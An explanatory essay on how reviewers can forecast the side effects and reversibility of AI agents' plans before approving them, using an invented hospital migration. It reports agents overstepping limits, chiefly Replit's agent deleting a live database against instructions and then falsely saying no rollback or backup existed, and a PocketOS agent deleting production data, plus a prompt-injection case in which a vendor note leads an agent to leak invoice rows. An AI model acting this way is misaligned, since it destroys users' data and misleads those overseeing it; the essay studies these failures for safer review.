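# Forecasting the consequences and side effects of AI-generated plans before approval

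## What a review before approval has to find out

Reviewing an AI-generated plan before approval means estimating what the plan would do before any of it happens. The plan is a written sequence of actions that an AI system proposes to take to reach a goal it was given, such as moving a firm's accounts to new software. A reviewer, who may be a person or another system, then approves, changes or refuses the plan. The reviewer has only the description of the actions, some knowledge of the systems and people they would affect, and whatever tests there is time for.

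Organisations reviewed proposed changes long before AI systems wrote them. West Texas A&M University's *CM-4 Impact Analysis* (2022) requires staff to analyse the security and privacy effects of a change to the university's information systems before making it. NHS organisations in England must follow a clinical risk standard, DCB0160, when they deploy health software, according to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*. With AI agents, which act through tools such as email and databases, the review is often just a prompt on a screen. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* names five roles a user can take towards an agent, and an "approver" is only one step more involved than a user who merely observes.

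A permission prompt usually shows one action, which can look harmless even when it completes a harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. An instruction hidden in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user allows this tool and trusts this recipient, and the file has an unremarkable name. The prompt doesn't show that the file came from the earlier copying step, which is why sending it would be wrong. A written plan at least shows the reviewer all the steps together, although it would not contain an instruction that arrives halfway through the work.

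Reviewers have to estimate a plan's consequences because they can seldom check the plan outright. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) distinguishes closed worlds, which largely come with a checker, from open ones, where verification is spread over many places. A fixed set of tests can settle whether a program sorts a list, but nobody has such a set for moving a hospital to new software.

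This kind of review depends on separating proposal, evaluation and execution. Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* described that separation for AI in early 2023, building on his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. Advanced AI was usually pictured as a single agent that both plans and acts, with plans that people might be unable to read. In Drexler's alternative, some models propose plans, others criticise and compare them, and separate agents carry out the chosen one in small steps, within budgets and schedules. One capable model could fill every role. The plan must be in a form that other components can interpret, and Drexler considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection. *Role Architectures*, his follow-up a month later, leaves the choice among plans to humans. Some readers objected that so many human decisions would be too slow, and that a system of well-behaved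 parts could still drift as a whole, for instance towards ever larger budgets. Drexler's proposal also doesn't settle how an evaluator would know what a plan will do.

### A hospital's plan

Take an invented case. A hospital wants to replace its appointment-booking system and gives the job to an AI agent. The goal is that patients book, change and cancel appointments in the new system, and that the hospital stops paying for the old one. The agent studies both systems and proposes six steps:

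1. Export 400,000 patient records from the old booking system.
2. Import the records into the new system.
3. Switch the hospital's website to the new system.
4. Text every patient a link to the new booking page.
5. Cancel the licence for the old system.
6. Delete the old database.

Each step is ordinary IT work. A busy administrator might well approve all six in the time it takes to read them.

### Four questions

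A review has to answer four questions about such a plan:

- Does it reach its goal?
- What else does it change?
- How bad could those changes be?
- Can anyone undo them?

A plan can complete every step without reaching its goal. If the new system silently skips three records in every hundred, all six steps may finish without an error, but thousands of the hospital's patients will still be unable to find their appointments.

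Everything else the plan changes is a side effect, whether harmful or not. A quieter telephone desk would be a side effect. A reviewer does better to list neutral changes as well as harmful ones, since a later step or a neighbouring system can make them harmful. For example, new patient numbers do no damage until the laboratory looks for a patient under the old number. People tend to think only of harmful side effects. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) had people compare plans for repairing damage and asked them about "side harms" such as downtime, disruption and legal or ethical risks.

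The severity of a change depends on who it affects as well as how many. A skipped record may mean that someone has to rebook a flu vaccination, or that a cancer patient never comes back for a scan. An average over the 400,000 would hide that cancer patient, so the reviewer needs an idea of both the typical case and the worst plausible one.

An action is reversible if the hospital can afterwards restore the earlier state by means it already has. Compensation offsets part of an effect without restoring that state, as a refund does. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives examples from office software. A user can untick a box on a form before submitting it and can send a cancellation message after a mistaken notification, but cannot recover a deleted account archive. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration. A complete record of the earlier state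 must exist, the person acting must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. A backup therefore cannot undo a disclosure. They also rightly treat reversibility and severity separately, because an action that someone can later compensate for may do serious harm in the meantime.

Simple approval rules tend to cover only part of what a review has to find out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that brings in a human if the chance of success falls below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds the agent's spending limit. The hospital's import step could pass all three tests because it will probably run, staff can empty the new system and start again, and the import costs almost nothing. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes sorting actions by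 reversibility and by how much damage a mistake would do. This comes closer to what a review needs, but a reviewer can only judge the severity and reversibility of side effects that somebody has thought of.

### A first guess at the side effects

An attentive reader with ten minutes and no special method might go through the hospital's steps in order and ask who would notice each one. Several of the consequences this reader would guess have already happened somewhere.

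The export creates a second copy of 400,000 people's data, and the plan doesn't specify who may read the copy or when it will be deleted. The export also captures the records at a single moment, while reception keeps taking bookings. NHS England's *Data Migration* calls the time between the final data extract and the start of live use the cut-over period, and mentions that it involves manual and duplicate data entry. The agent's plan has no step for appointments that patients make or cancel during this period.

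The import may damage records. VA OIG, the inspectorate of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, found that faults in the migration to a new health-record system gave some patients the wrong name, gender or contact details. The change may also drop something the old system did without anyone thinking about it. When a New Zealand hospital changed its system for ordering scans in April 2019, the system stopped accepting recurring requests, so each future scan needed a new referral. Radiology Business reported, in *Radiology referral system change led to deadly cancer diagnosis delay*, that a woman's cancer was diagnosed late as a result and that she later died. According to the Otago Daily Times, the official investigation found that nobody had checked whether patients already on surveillance schedules would drop off them. Most such losses do less harm. Digital Health reported that after a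 faulty migration at an NHS trust, 19 of 1,567 identified patients had waited more than two years for a follow-up appointment they still needed, and that the trust found no harm from the delay.

Switching the website breaks links in printed letters and on family doctors' pages. It may also cause problems even if every record stays intact. Sheffield Teaching Hospitals started using a new record system in July 2025. Digital Health's *Patients complain about disruption following new EPR in Sheffield* describes complaints about outpatient bookings and waiting lists. The trust's chief executive denied that it had lost waiting-list information, which could be true even if the complaints are accurate.

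The text messages go to whatever numbers the import produced. If a number is wrong, a stranger learns that somebody is a patient at the hospital. Other messages reach the families of patients who have died, or people who cannot read them. Some patients will think the link is a scam, and a scammer could copy the message the same day. Thousands of people may phone at once. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, has examined booking system communications that ignore the patient's needs, and why patients stop being followed up after an appointment is cancelled, rescheduled or missed.

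Other systems may depend on the old one, and it may also send letters to family doctors, so cancelling its licence could affect more than the accounts. Pulse reported that when hospital letters fail to arrive, patients miss appointments and doctors prescribe the wrong drugs.

If the agent deletes the database, staff lose the only copy they could check the import against. In 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, deleted a storage volume that held both the live database and its backups. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that recent bookings went missing and staff had to reconstruct data by hand. The agent acted on its own initiative, so nobody had a plan to refuse, and Mondaq's *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* lists the lack of a confirmation step among the causes. The hospital's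 agent has announced its deletion in advance, so staff can still refuse it.

The order of the steps may matter more than any one of them. Errors from the import would come to light over months, as patients miss appointments, and by then the hospital would have deleted the records it needs to correct them. A reviewer who judges the six steps separately could easily overlook this, and no one can tell from the list above how much else is missing from it.

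### False approval and false rejection

The reviewer can err by approving a plan that has a serious flaw (a false approval) or by refusing or sending back a plan that has none (a false rejection).

A false rejection leaves the hospital with a few more weeks of licence fees and some wasted staff time, and it can still approve the plan later. The harm from a false approval falls mostly on patients, who had no say in the decision, and part of that harm may be permanent. Suppose, for illustration, that a false approval costs £2 million, a false rejection costs £20,000, and correct decisions cost nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the plan has a serious flaw. Approving then costs *p* × £2,000,000 on average, and refusing costs (1 − *p*) × £20,000. The two are equal when *p* is 20,000 / 2,020,000, or just under 1%, so a reviewer who is 95% sure that the plan is sound should still send it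 back. If the two errors cost the same, the break-even point would be 50%. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) also concludes, without a calculation, that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it deserves before anyone carries it out.

Rejecting a good plan can also do more harm than approving a bad one. If the old booking system were failing every week, delaying its replacement would hurt patients too. False rejections are hard to spot afterwards, because nobody sees how a rejected plan would have turned out.

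A reviewer who refuses everything never makes a false approval but is useless, so Hossain and colleagues measured both the share of forbidden requests that people approved and the share of legitimate ones. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), the instructions to an AI supervisor count it as an error both to disrupt an agent that would have succeeded and to let an agent make a mistake. Too much caution can also cause false approvals, because people who face too many approval prompts start to click "approve" by reflex. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* calls this approval fatigue.

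### The methods and what they need

The least demanding review is ten minutes of guessing. The alternatives have different requirements, which often determine whether a reviewer can use them at all. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) presents a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the computer's files, shows an approver the effects, and rolls back the commands that the approver blocks. It contrasts this with ToolEmu, in which a language model imitates what a software tool would do, so nothing has to run. The hospital can rehearse the import on a copy of its database, but it can't use a copy to find out how patients will respond to the text message.

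Costs differ just as widely. People in the study by Hossain and colleagues typically spent 33 to 39 seconds on a request when they could see the full history behind it. Checks by models are cheap to repeat because, as *Role Architectures* points out, the money goes to computing time rather than salaries. The costs below are rough guesses for a plan of the hospital's size. A reviewer who uses several methods still has to weigh their findings together.

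| Method | Input | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the changes each step makes | The plan and an inventory of connected systems | Hours |
| Checking whether each step is reversible | Backups, access rights, contracts | Hours, or days with a trial restore |
| Dry run (going through the steps where they change nothing real) or simulator (a program that computes what would follow from an action) | A copy of the system, or explicit rules for how it behaves | Days to months to build, then little per run |
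| World model (a trained model that predicts the next state from the present state and an action) | Many records of past states, actions and results | High for training, then seconds per prediction |
| Critic (a model that looks for faults in a plan and reports them) | The plan and background documents | Minutes of computing, plus staff time to check the reports |
| Premortem (imagining that the plan has failed and asking why) or formal hazard analysis | Staff who know the work, and a description of the process | An hour or two for a premortem, weeks for a full analysis |
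| Red team or wargame (people or models play opponents of the plan) | Players and a briefing on what opponents want | Days to weeks |
| Forecasting how people will respond | Surveys, past behaviour or a small trial | Days to months |
| Base rate (how often an outcome occurs in comparable cases) | Records of similar past projects | Hours if the records exist |

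## Listing what the plan changes: the frame and ramification problems

A reviewer who wants to do better than ten minutes of guessing can take the plan one action at a time and write down what each action needs and what it changes. AI researchers have had a notation for this since 1971, when Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published STRIPS, a language for describing actions to planning programs. Lin (2003), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, describes the form now in use. Each action has a precondition, which must hold before anyone can carry it out, an add list of the statements it makes true, and a delete list of the statements it makes false. The fifth step of the hospital's plan might look like this:

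- Action: cancel the licence for the old booking system
- Precondition: the licence is active
- Add: the hospital owes no further licence fees
- Delete: the licence is active

Anything on neither list stays as it was. With all six steps in this form, a program or a reviewer with patience can work out the state of the hospital's systems after each one.

The weakness of this approach is that the lists may omit effects. The description above, for instance, implies that any letters the old system sends to family doctors will keep going out after the hospital cancels the licence. Lin considers it difficult, if not impossible, to list every effect of an action in a complex domain. His example is a large computer program with many pointers, variables that refer to places in memory. When one pointer's value changes, so do the values of all the others that point to the same place. A programmer can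 state that rule in a sentence but would struggle to list the pointers it affects.

### Why the list is hard to complete

The frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, is the problem of specifying what an action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a red object in a house that someone paints blue and then moves to the garden. One rule covers how painting changes colour, and another covers how moving changes position. In ordinary logic, these two rules don't imply that the object in the garden is blue, because neither excludes a change of colour during the move. Someone has to add that moving an object does not affect its colour and that painting it does not affect its position. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N extra statements. Six steps and 500 facts about the hospital would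 require nearly 3,000. STRIPS avoids these statements by assuming that anything an action's description omits stays the same, even if the omission is a mistake.

The ramification problem arises from indirect effects. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) defines these as effects that are not part of any action's description but follow from general laws about how parts of the world depend on one another. If a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard and there is a spoon in the cup, the spoon moves too. The loss of the letters to family doctors is also an indirect effect.

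The qualification problem is that an action usually depends on many preconditions, which are hard to list exhaustively (Wu and Liu, 2025, *ProRAC*). The licence has to be active before the hospital can cancel it, but the contract may also require three months' notice, and perhaps only the finance director can sign. A reviewer who adds both of these conditions will probably think of a third later.

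### The Yale shooting problem

An obvious remedy for the frame problem is to assume by default that an action leaves a fact unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot accommodate this rule because it never lets new information remove an earlier conclusion, and a default conclusion must be withdrawn when there is an exception, for instance when someone moves the red object into a pot of paint. Researchers therefore built nonmonotonic logics, which allow conclusions to be withdrawn. In McCarthy's version, an event that stops a fact from being true counts as an abnormality, and the reasoner assumes no more abnormalities than the known facts require.

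Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, showed that this goes wrong in a very short story. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person who was alive at the start. There are three axioms: loading a gun makes it loaded; shooting someone with a loaded gun kills them, which is an abnormality; and every fact survives an event unless there is an abnormality. Any human reader concludes that the person is dead.

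The axioms allow an ending besides the intended one. In the intended ending, the gun stays loaded during the wait and the shot kills the person, which counts as one abnormality. In the other, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait and the person survives. The unloading is the only abnormality in this ending, because the shot no longer changes anything. No ending can have fewer abnormalities than these two, so the logic supports only the conclusion that the person is alive or dead.

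Yoav Shoham proposed preferring the ending in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, and this gives the right answer. Hanks and McDermott pointed out that the answer would be less convincing if several years passed between the wait and the shot, since someone might well have unloaded the gun by then. They also objected that people were choosing the rule because they already knew which answer they wanted. The hospital faces a version of the same problem if staff make a backup before the import and delete the old database four months later. They are assuming that the backup still works, and they should test it again on the day of the deletion.

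### Successor-state axioms

In 1991 Raymond Reiter dealt with the frame problem by writing one axiom for each fact, containing everything that can change it. For a fact F, an action a and a situation s, the axiom is:

F(do(a, s)) ≡ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ [F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s)]

Here do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing a in s. The term γ⁺ covers all the ways in which an action can make F true, and γ⁻ all the ways in which an action can make it false. In words, F is true after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false. The shooting story needs two of these axioms:

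Loaded(do(a, s)) ≡ a = load ∨ Loaded(s)

Alive(do(a, s)) ≡ Alive(s) ∧ ¬[a = shoot ∧ Loaded(s)]

According to the axiom for Loaded, a loaded gun stays loaded whatever anyone does next. The gun is therefore still loaded after the wait, and by the axiom for Alive, the shot kills the person. This rules out the ending with the unloaded gun.

The hospital would now need 500 axioms instead of nearly 3,000 extra statements. However, the method works only if somebody has listed every cause of change. People do unload guns, but the axiom for Loaded rules this out because nobody listed unloading as a cause. A gap in the list therefore produces a definite but false conclusion. Changes that nobody brings about, such as a licence expiring at midnight, must also be listed as if they were actions.

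### Causal rules for indirect effects

Reiter's axiom does not make indirect effects any easier to find. The one for "letters go out to family doctors" would have to list every action that might stop the old system, such as cancelling the licence, switching off the server or deleting the database. Researchers found that general constraints alone, such as "letters go out only while the old system is running", are too weak for a program to derive the indirect effects from them, though they seem simpler to write than a full list.

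The usual example is a suitcase with two latches, which springs open when both are up. Suppose the suitcase is closed with the left latch up and the right latch down, and someone lifts the right latch. The constraint "if both latches are up, the suitcase is open" holds if the suitcase opens, but also if the left latch drops and the suitcase stays closed. Each outcome changes only one other thing, so a preference for small changes does not help choose between them. The constraint is logically equivalent to "if the suitcase is closed and the right latch is up, the left latch is down". It does not include the common knowledge that lifting the latches opens the suitcase and that a closed suitcase does not pull a latch down.

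Lin (1995), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions*, argued that the rules have to mention causation explicitly. Lin introduced the expression Caused(p, v, s), which means that something causes the statement p to have the truth value v in the state s. The suitcase rule then becomes a one-way rule that both latches being up causes "open" to be true. McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, required the state after an action to differ as little as possible from the state before it and to contain no change without a cause. Nothing causes the left latch to drop, so the suitcase opens.

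Lin's later system turns causal rules back into STRIPS lists. The user supplies the direct effects of each action and a set of rules about the domain, for example that a package inside a truck is wherever the truck is. The program then works out, for each fact, an axiom much like Reiter's. Direct effects depend on the state before the action, and the causal rules apply to the state after it, so one indirect effect can lead to another. Two rules would be enough for the hospital's letters:

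- If the licence is not active, this causes the old system to stop running.
- If the old system is not running, this causes the letters to family doctors to stop.

The delete list for cancelling the licence now also contains "the old system is running" and "letters go out to family doctors". Neither rule mentions an action, so the rule about letters would also apply to a power cut. Circular rules can leave an outcome undecided. Lin gives the example of a fact that causes itself. If it was false before the action, the rule allows it to be either true or false afterwards.

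*Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) derives indirect effects without causal rules, using logical inference from the statements an action adds or removes and the definitions of the domain. A derived fact disappears only if every set of statements that supports it has lost a member. If the hospital's letters can go out through either of two systems, stopping one does not stop the letters. When an action's effects contradict the definitions, the method reports the contradiction instead of quietly repairing it. A reviewer would want to know about this, but somebody still has to write the definitions. Rules and definitions also suit software and contracts better than patients, who may respond to a change in ways nobody wrote down.

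### Which facts belong on the list

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the logical frame problem as "more-or-less solved". Those solutions work on a set of facts that somebody has already chosen, and philosophers have mostly worried about that choice. Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs could keep them roughly accurate after each action. Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program would determine which beliefs to re-examine.

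The robot with the cup could check every fact in its database, but a robot with anything like human knowledge would have far too many to check. Many programs update only the facts that an action plainly changes, which Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. The robot then records the cup's new position and doesn't check the spoon. It is hard to limit the robot to the relevant facts, because relevance depends on the task. Someone making tea needs to know that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, while someone cleaning the cupboard needs to know that the shelf is bare. Fodor thought that anything might turn out to be relevant, and called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

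McDermott argued in his defence that people make mistakes too. A novice chess player, for example, can see the whole board and still miss what a move will lead to. Fodor answered that knowing people make mistakes doesn't help us decide where the robot should stop looking. That seems right, but a hospital can manage without a general theory of relevance. A finite number of programs read its booking database, and the IT department can find most of them. The ways patients and their families use a booking page are much more open-ended.

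Fodor also defined a "fridgeon" as any particle in the universe at a time when his fridge is switched on. Turning the fridge off changes a fact about every particle, so the idea that most actions leave most things unchanged only works with a sensible choice of facts. For example, the hospital's export might update a "last exported" date on all 400,000 records. Those updates deserve at most one line in a review, and less attention than whether patients can find their appointments.

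### Language models on tests of indirect effects

A reviewer might ask a language model to list a plan's changes. *ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) tested a closely related skill with puzzles about stacking blocks, driving trucks and similar tasks. The models read the starting state, the rules and a sequence of 1, 10 or 19 actions, then answered questions about the result. For some questions, the researchers added facts that actions change only indirectly, up to four levels deep. For example, a block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it, and "stable" if it is clear and on the table. Lifting one block can therefore make another stable, although the description of lifting doesn't mention stability.

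The table gives the share of correct answers when the rules included indirect effects. Both models date from 2024, so these scores are history.

| Number of actions | GPT-4o, free answer | o1-preview, free answer | GPT-4o, true/false | o1-preview, true/false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 25% | 81% | 86% |
| 10 | 0% | 23% | 57% | 79% |
| 19 | 0% | 8% | 57% | 71% |

GPT-4o scored between 76% and 83% on free-answer questions about the effects of an action when the rules included no indirect effects. When indirect effects were added, it often left them out altogether, even though the prompt spelled out the rules. Handa and colleagues suspect that it was relying on its memory of the original puzzles, which are public. o1-preview found most of the indirect effects but omitted some from its final answers and had trouble with negated statements.

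The overall free-answer score for o1-preview, 18.4%, is only seven correct answers out of 38, and guessing would get half of the true/false questions right. Even so, the gap between the two kinds of question matters for a review. "What does this step change?" calls for a free answer. "Does this step stop the letters to family doctors?" is closer to true/false and so easier for a model, but the reviewer must already have thought of the letters to ask it.

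More recently, Wu and Liu had models check each action's preconditions and then rewrite the complete state after the action, before answering any questions. On questions about effects in one of the benchmark's transport puzzles, this raised GPT-4o's score from 45.5% to 91.3% and DeepSeek-V3's from 52.2% to 100%. The method sometimes lowered scores. GPT-4o's score for listing the whole state fell from 80% to 53% in a puzzle about visiting places on a grid, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored lower in several puzzles. The effects questions cover direct effects as well as indirect ones, so scores on them do not show how well the models handle indirect effects.

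All these models are several generations old, and a current one may do much better. But the puzzles state every rule the model needs, and the prompt in Wu and Liu's tests even included a handwritten description of each action's preconditions and effects. A perfect score would show that a model can apply a complete list of rules, but nobody has such a list for the hospital.

Writing out the state can also mislead a model if what it writes is wrong. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes a test in which an agent could move a file that its history showed to be locked or unlocked. When the agent reasoned for itself, it moved the file in 4 of the locked cases and 37 of the unlocked ones. When the researchers substituted reasoning written for an unlocked file, it moved the locked file in 39 cases. A reviewer who lets a model track the state should therefore check what it has written after each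 step, as well as its conclusion.

### Listing the effects of the website switch

The third step of the hospital's plan is "Switch the hospital's website to the new system." A reviewer can list its effects as follows:

1. Make the action precise. Suppose the agent explains that the booking button will open the new system and that the old booking address will stop working.
2. Write the three lists. The preconditions are that the import has finished and the new system accepts bookings. The add list contains "the button opens the new system" and "new appointments go into the new database". The delete list contains "the old address works" and "new appointments go into the old database".
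3. For each item that changes, find out who or what uses it. The inventory of connected systems is one source. The web server's log is another, because it records which sites and programs request the old address. Receptionists will know things that are in neither.
4. Write a causal rule for each user and follow the chain until it reaches something that a patient or a member of staff would notice.
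5. Check the facts that later steps rely on. The text message in step 4 needs the new booking page to be working on the day it goes out, which may be weeks after the switch.
6. Spend a fixed time, perhaps fifteen minutes, on what else the action needs. For example, the new site needs a valid security certificate, and someone with access to the old settings should be on duty.

Steps 3 and 4 might produce this table for the invented hospital:

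| What changes | Who or what uses it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The old address stops working | Printed letters, family doctors' websites, reminders that the old system still sends | Patients reach an error page |
| The old address stops working | Patients who are halfway through a booking | They lose the booking, perhaps without realising |
| New appointments go into the new database | Receptionists who still have the old diary open | Two patients get the same slot |
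| New appointments go into the new database | The program that prints each clinic's list for the next day from the old database | A patient arrives and the clinic has no notes ready |
| New appointments go into the new database | The transport service, which reads the old database | Nobody collects a patient who cannot travel alone |

The broken links were already among the ten-minute guesses. The missing names on the clinic lists are worse, and a reviewer is unlikely to find them without asking what reads the old database. The reviewer sends the plan back and asks the agent to forward the old address to the new page, and to connect the clinic lists and the transport service to the new database before the switch. Connecting them also has effects, so that step needs its own lists.

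## Estimating whether the plan can be undone

After listing a plan's changes, a reviewer can ask whether anybody could undo each one. In planning research, an action that turns state s into state s′ is reversible in s if some sequence of further actions leads from s′ back to s. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) examines a stronger property, uniform reversibility, which requires a single sequence that works whatever the state was before the action.

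If the hospital's new booking system is empty before the import, staff can undo the import by deleting every record in the system. But if one clinic has been trying the system out and has already entered 2,000 patients, the same deletion would remove those patients too. The import may be reversible in both cases, but staff have to know what the system contained beforehand.

Reversibility also changes as a plan proceeds. The hospital can point its website back to the old system the day after the switch, but not once it has cancelled the old system's licence. A reviewer who scored the website switch on its own would call it reversible and overlook the effect of the cancellation.

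### Restoration and compensation

The formal definition covers only the facts recorded in the state. If the state records which messages are in the hospital's outbox but not what patients have read, a text message looks reversible because staff can delete it from the outbox. Waghmare and Sufi's three requirements for exact restoration (a full record, the power to restore it unaided, and no outside observer) are stricter, and any one can fail while the others hold. An audit log might contain every old value even though nobody at the hospital has permission to restore them. Replit, a company that sells an AI coding service, warns customers that restoring a backup replaces their current data, and that they need its support team to get that data back.

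When an action can't be exactly reversed, it may still be possible to compensate for it, as when someone cancels a ticket and pays a fee. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) proves that if an agent can only compensate for an action, and the user's wishes later change and conflict with it, no planner can avoid the loss that compensation involves. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but the result is useful in practice because it means that only changing the tools or delaying the action can reduce that loss.

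Restoring an earlier state can also destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi ran tests in which one edit to a file represented an agent's mistake and a later edit represented a colleague's work. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work every time. A program that merged the versions preserved that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file unchanged when they were on the same line. If the hospital restores Monday's copy of its booking database on Friday, it loses every appointment patients made in between.

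### The Replit database deletion

Asking the agent whether it could undo an action may not be enough. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an application Jason Lemkin was building with it, although he had told it to change nothing. SaaStr, the community for software entrepreneurs that Lemkin runs, counted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles in the deleted database.

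According to the agent's messages, a rollback was impossible and no version of the database had survived. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway, and it worked, according to his post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the agent had also denied that automatic backups existed, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work on a demo application containing real data. The Stack quoted Replit's documentation, which already listed database changes as covered by a rollback.

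Most of this account comes from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Fortune (2025) reported that he promised to separate development databases from live ones, improve rollbacks and add a mode in which the agent can only plan.

The agent was too pessimistic. A user who believed it might have rebuilt the data by hand or overwritten the copy that could have restored it. Before approval, wrongly claiming that a plan can be undone would be more dangerous, because a reviewer is more likely to approve a plan that seems reversible. A trial restore is better evidence of whether the plan can be undone than the agent's answer.

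Few agents have an undo function to test. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found a rollback mechanism in only 27. Mechanisms for undoing outside effects, such as payments, were even rarer.

### Declaring a class for each action

Waghmare and Sufi propose that somebody should decide in advance how reversible each of an agent's tools is. They use five classes:

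| Class | Criterion | Suggested policy for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The action meets all three requirements for exact restoration | Act, then notify someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within a budget that someone has approved |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
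| R4, irreversible | The action discloses information, or destroys something beyond recovery | Never act without authorisation |

Their classifier is an ordinary program with no language model in it. When an agent is about to use a tool, the program works as follows:

1. Look up the tool in a registry, which gives the class of its broadest effect and the reason for it.
2. Compare the details of the request with the rules for that tool. A rule may lower the class for a narrow, safe use, such as previewing an edit. If no rule matches, the class stays as it is.
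3. If the registry has no entry for the tool, use the safety labels from its maker, provided that the organisation trusts them. Otherwise, choose R4.
4. Apply any exceptions that the organisation has recorded. For example, a file edit may drop to R1 if the software confirms that it has saved the old version first. No exception can lower the class of a disclosure.
5. Ask a person about anything in R2, R3 or R4, and leave existing permissions in force for R0 and R1.

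The registry covers 536 tools. It puts 333 of them in R0 and 115 of the remaining 203 in R4. These are draft judgements. In the paper's own check, Sufi rated a sample of 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Only 75 of Sufi's ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. One coauthor's assisted ratings can't establish which labels are right. Some of the disagreements came from different assumptions about who might see a change or who would carry out the recovery, so a reviewer should write those assumptions next to the score.

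The classes did not reduce the number of approval requests either. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs by agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to compare their own system with a simple rule based on reading and writing. Once the agent has read something, their system also treats any action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. In 1,209 ordinary runs, their system would have triggered 1,904 approval requests and the simple rule 1,895, or about 1.6 per run for each. But in 29 runs where an attack succeeded and the researchers could identify the harmful action, their system would have paused at all 29 actions and the simple rule at 18. The whole difference came from counting web page retrieval as a possible leak.

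Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that their classifier assumes a tool does what the agent asks. It doesn't make backups, detect effects missing from the registry, or check whether an outsider has seen a change. It passed all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from the same rules. They have no evidence that it reduces harm in real use. A single label can also be too coarse. When they closed and reopened a browser tab with an unsaved draft in a plain text box, Chromium and Firefox restored the draft, but Safari did not.

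### Searching for a way back

A class indicates how hard an action is to undo without necessarily showing how to do it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have a program look for the actual sequence. A person first describes how each tool's effects could be reversed and gives each description a weight *w* between 0 and 1, according to how confident they are in it. The program then scores an action by the kind of description it has:

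| Description | Score |
|---|---|
| Another action exactly undoes it | *w* |
| It is reversible while a certain condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another action compensates for it, with a loss of *l* | *w* × (1 − *l*) |
| It uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system, such as an email | 0 |

Before the agent changes anything, POLAR takes four steps:

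1. Rebuild the current state from the database and the record of what the agent has done.
2. Go through the proposed actions from last to first, looking for something that would undo each one.
3. Give the whole sequence the score of its weakest step.
4. Refuse the action if there is no complete sequence or the score is below 0.80.

If compensation loses 10% of the value, a compensable action with a weight of 0.95 scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and passes. If it loses 20%, the action scores 0.76 and fails. Scoring a plan by its weakest step prevents safe steps from offsetting a dangerous one. If five of the hospital's steps scored 1 and the deletion scored 0, the average would be 0.83, which is high enough to pass. However, a plan with ten doubtful steps at 0.81 passes as easily as a plan with one.

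Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer-service tasks. They compared each model's mean reward, a score between 0 and 1 for how well the agent did its tasks, with and without POLAR.

| Type of task | Models that improved | Largest gain in reward | Largest loss in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 of 6 | 0.18 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.12 (Qwen3.5-27B) |
| Retail | 1 of 6 | 0.03 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.24 (gpt-oss-120B) |
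| Telecom | 3 of 6 | 0.05 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.06 (Qwen3.5-27B) |

Only eight of the 18 results are improvements. The two models that did best on airline and retail tasks without POLAR did worse on both when it was added. In retail, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations because they have outside effects, although customers often have good reason to ask for them. These blocks may well be false rejections, but nobody labelled the blocked actions as harmful or harmless.

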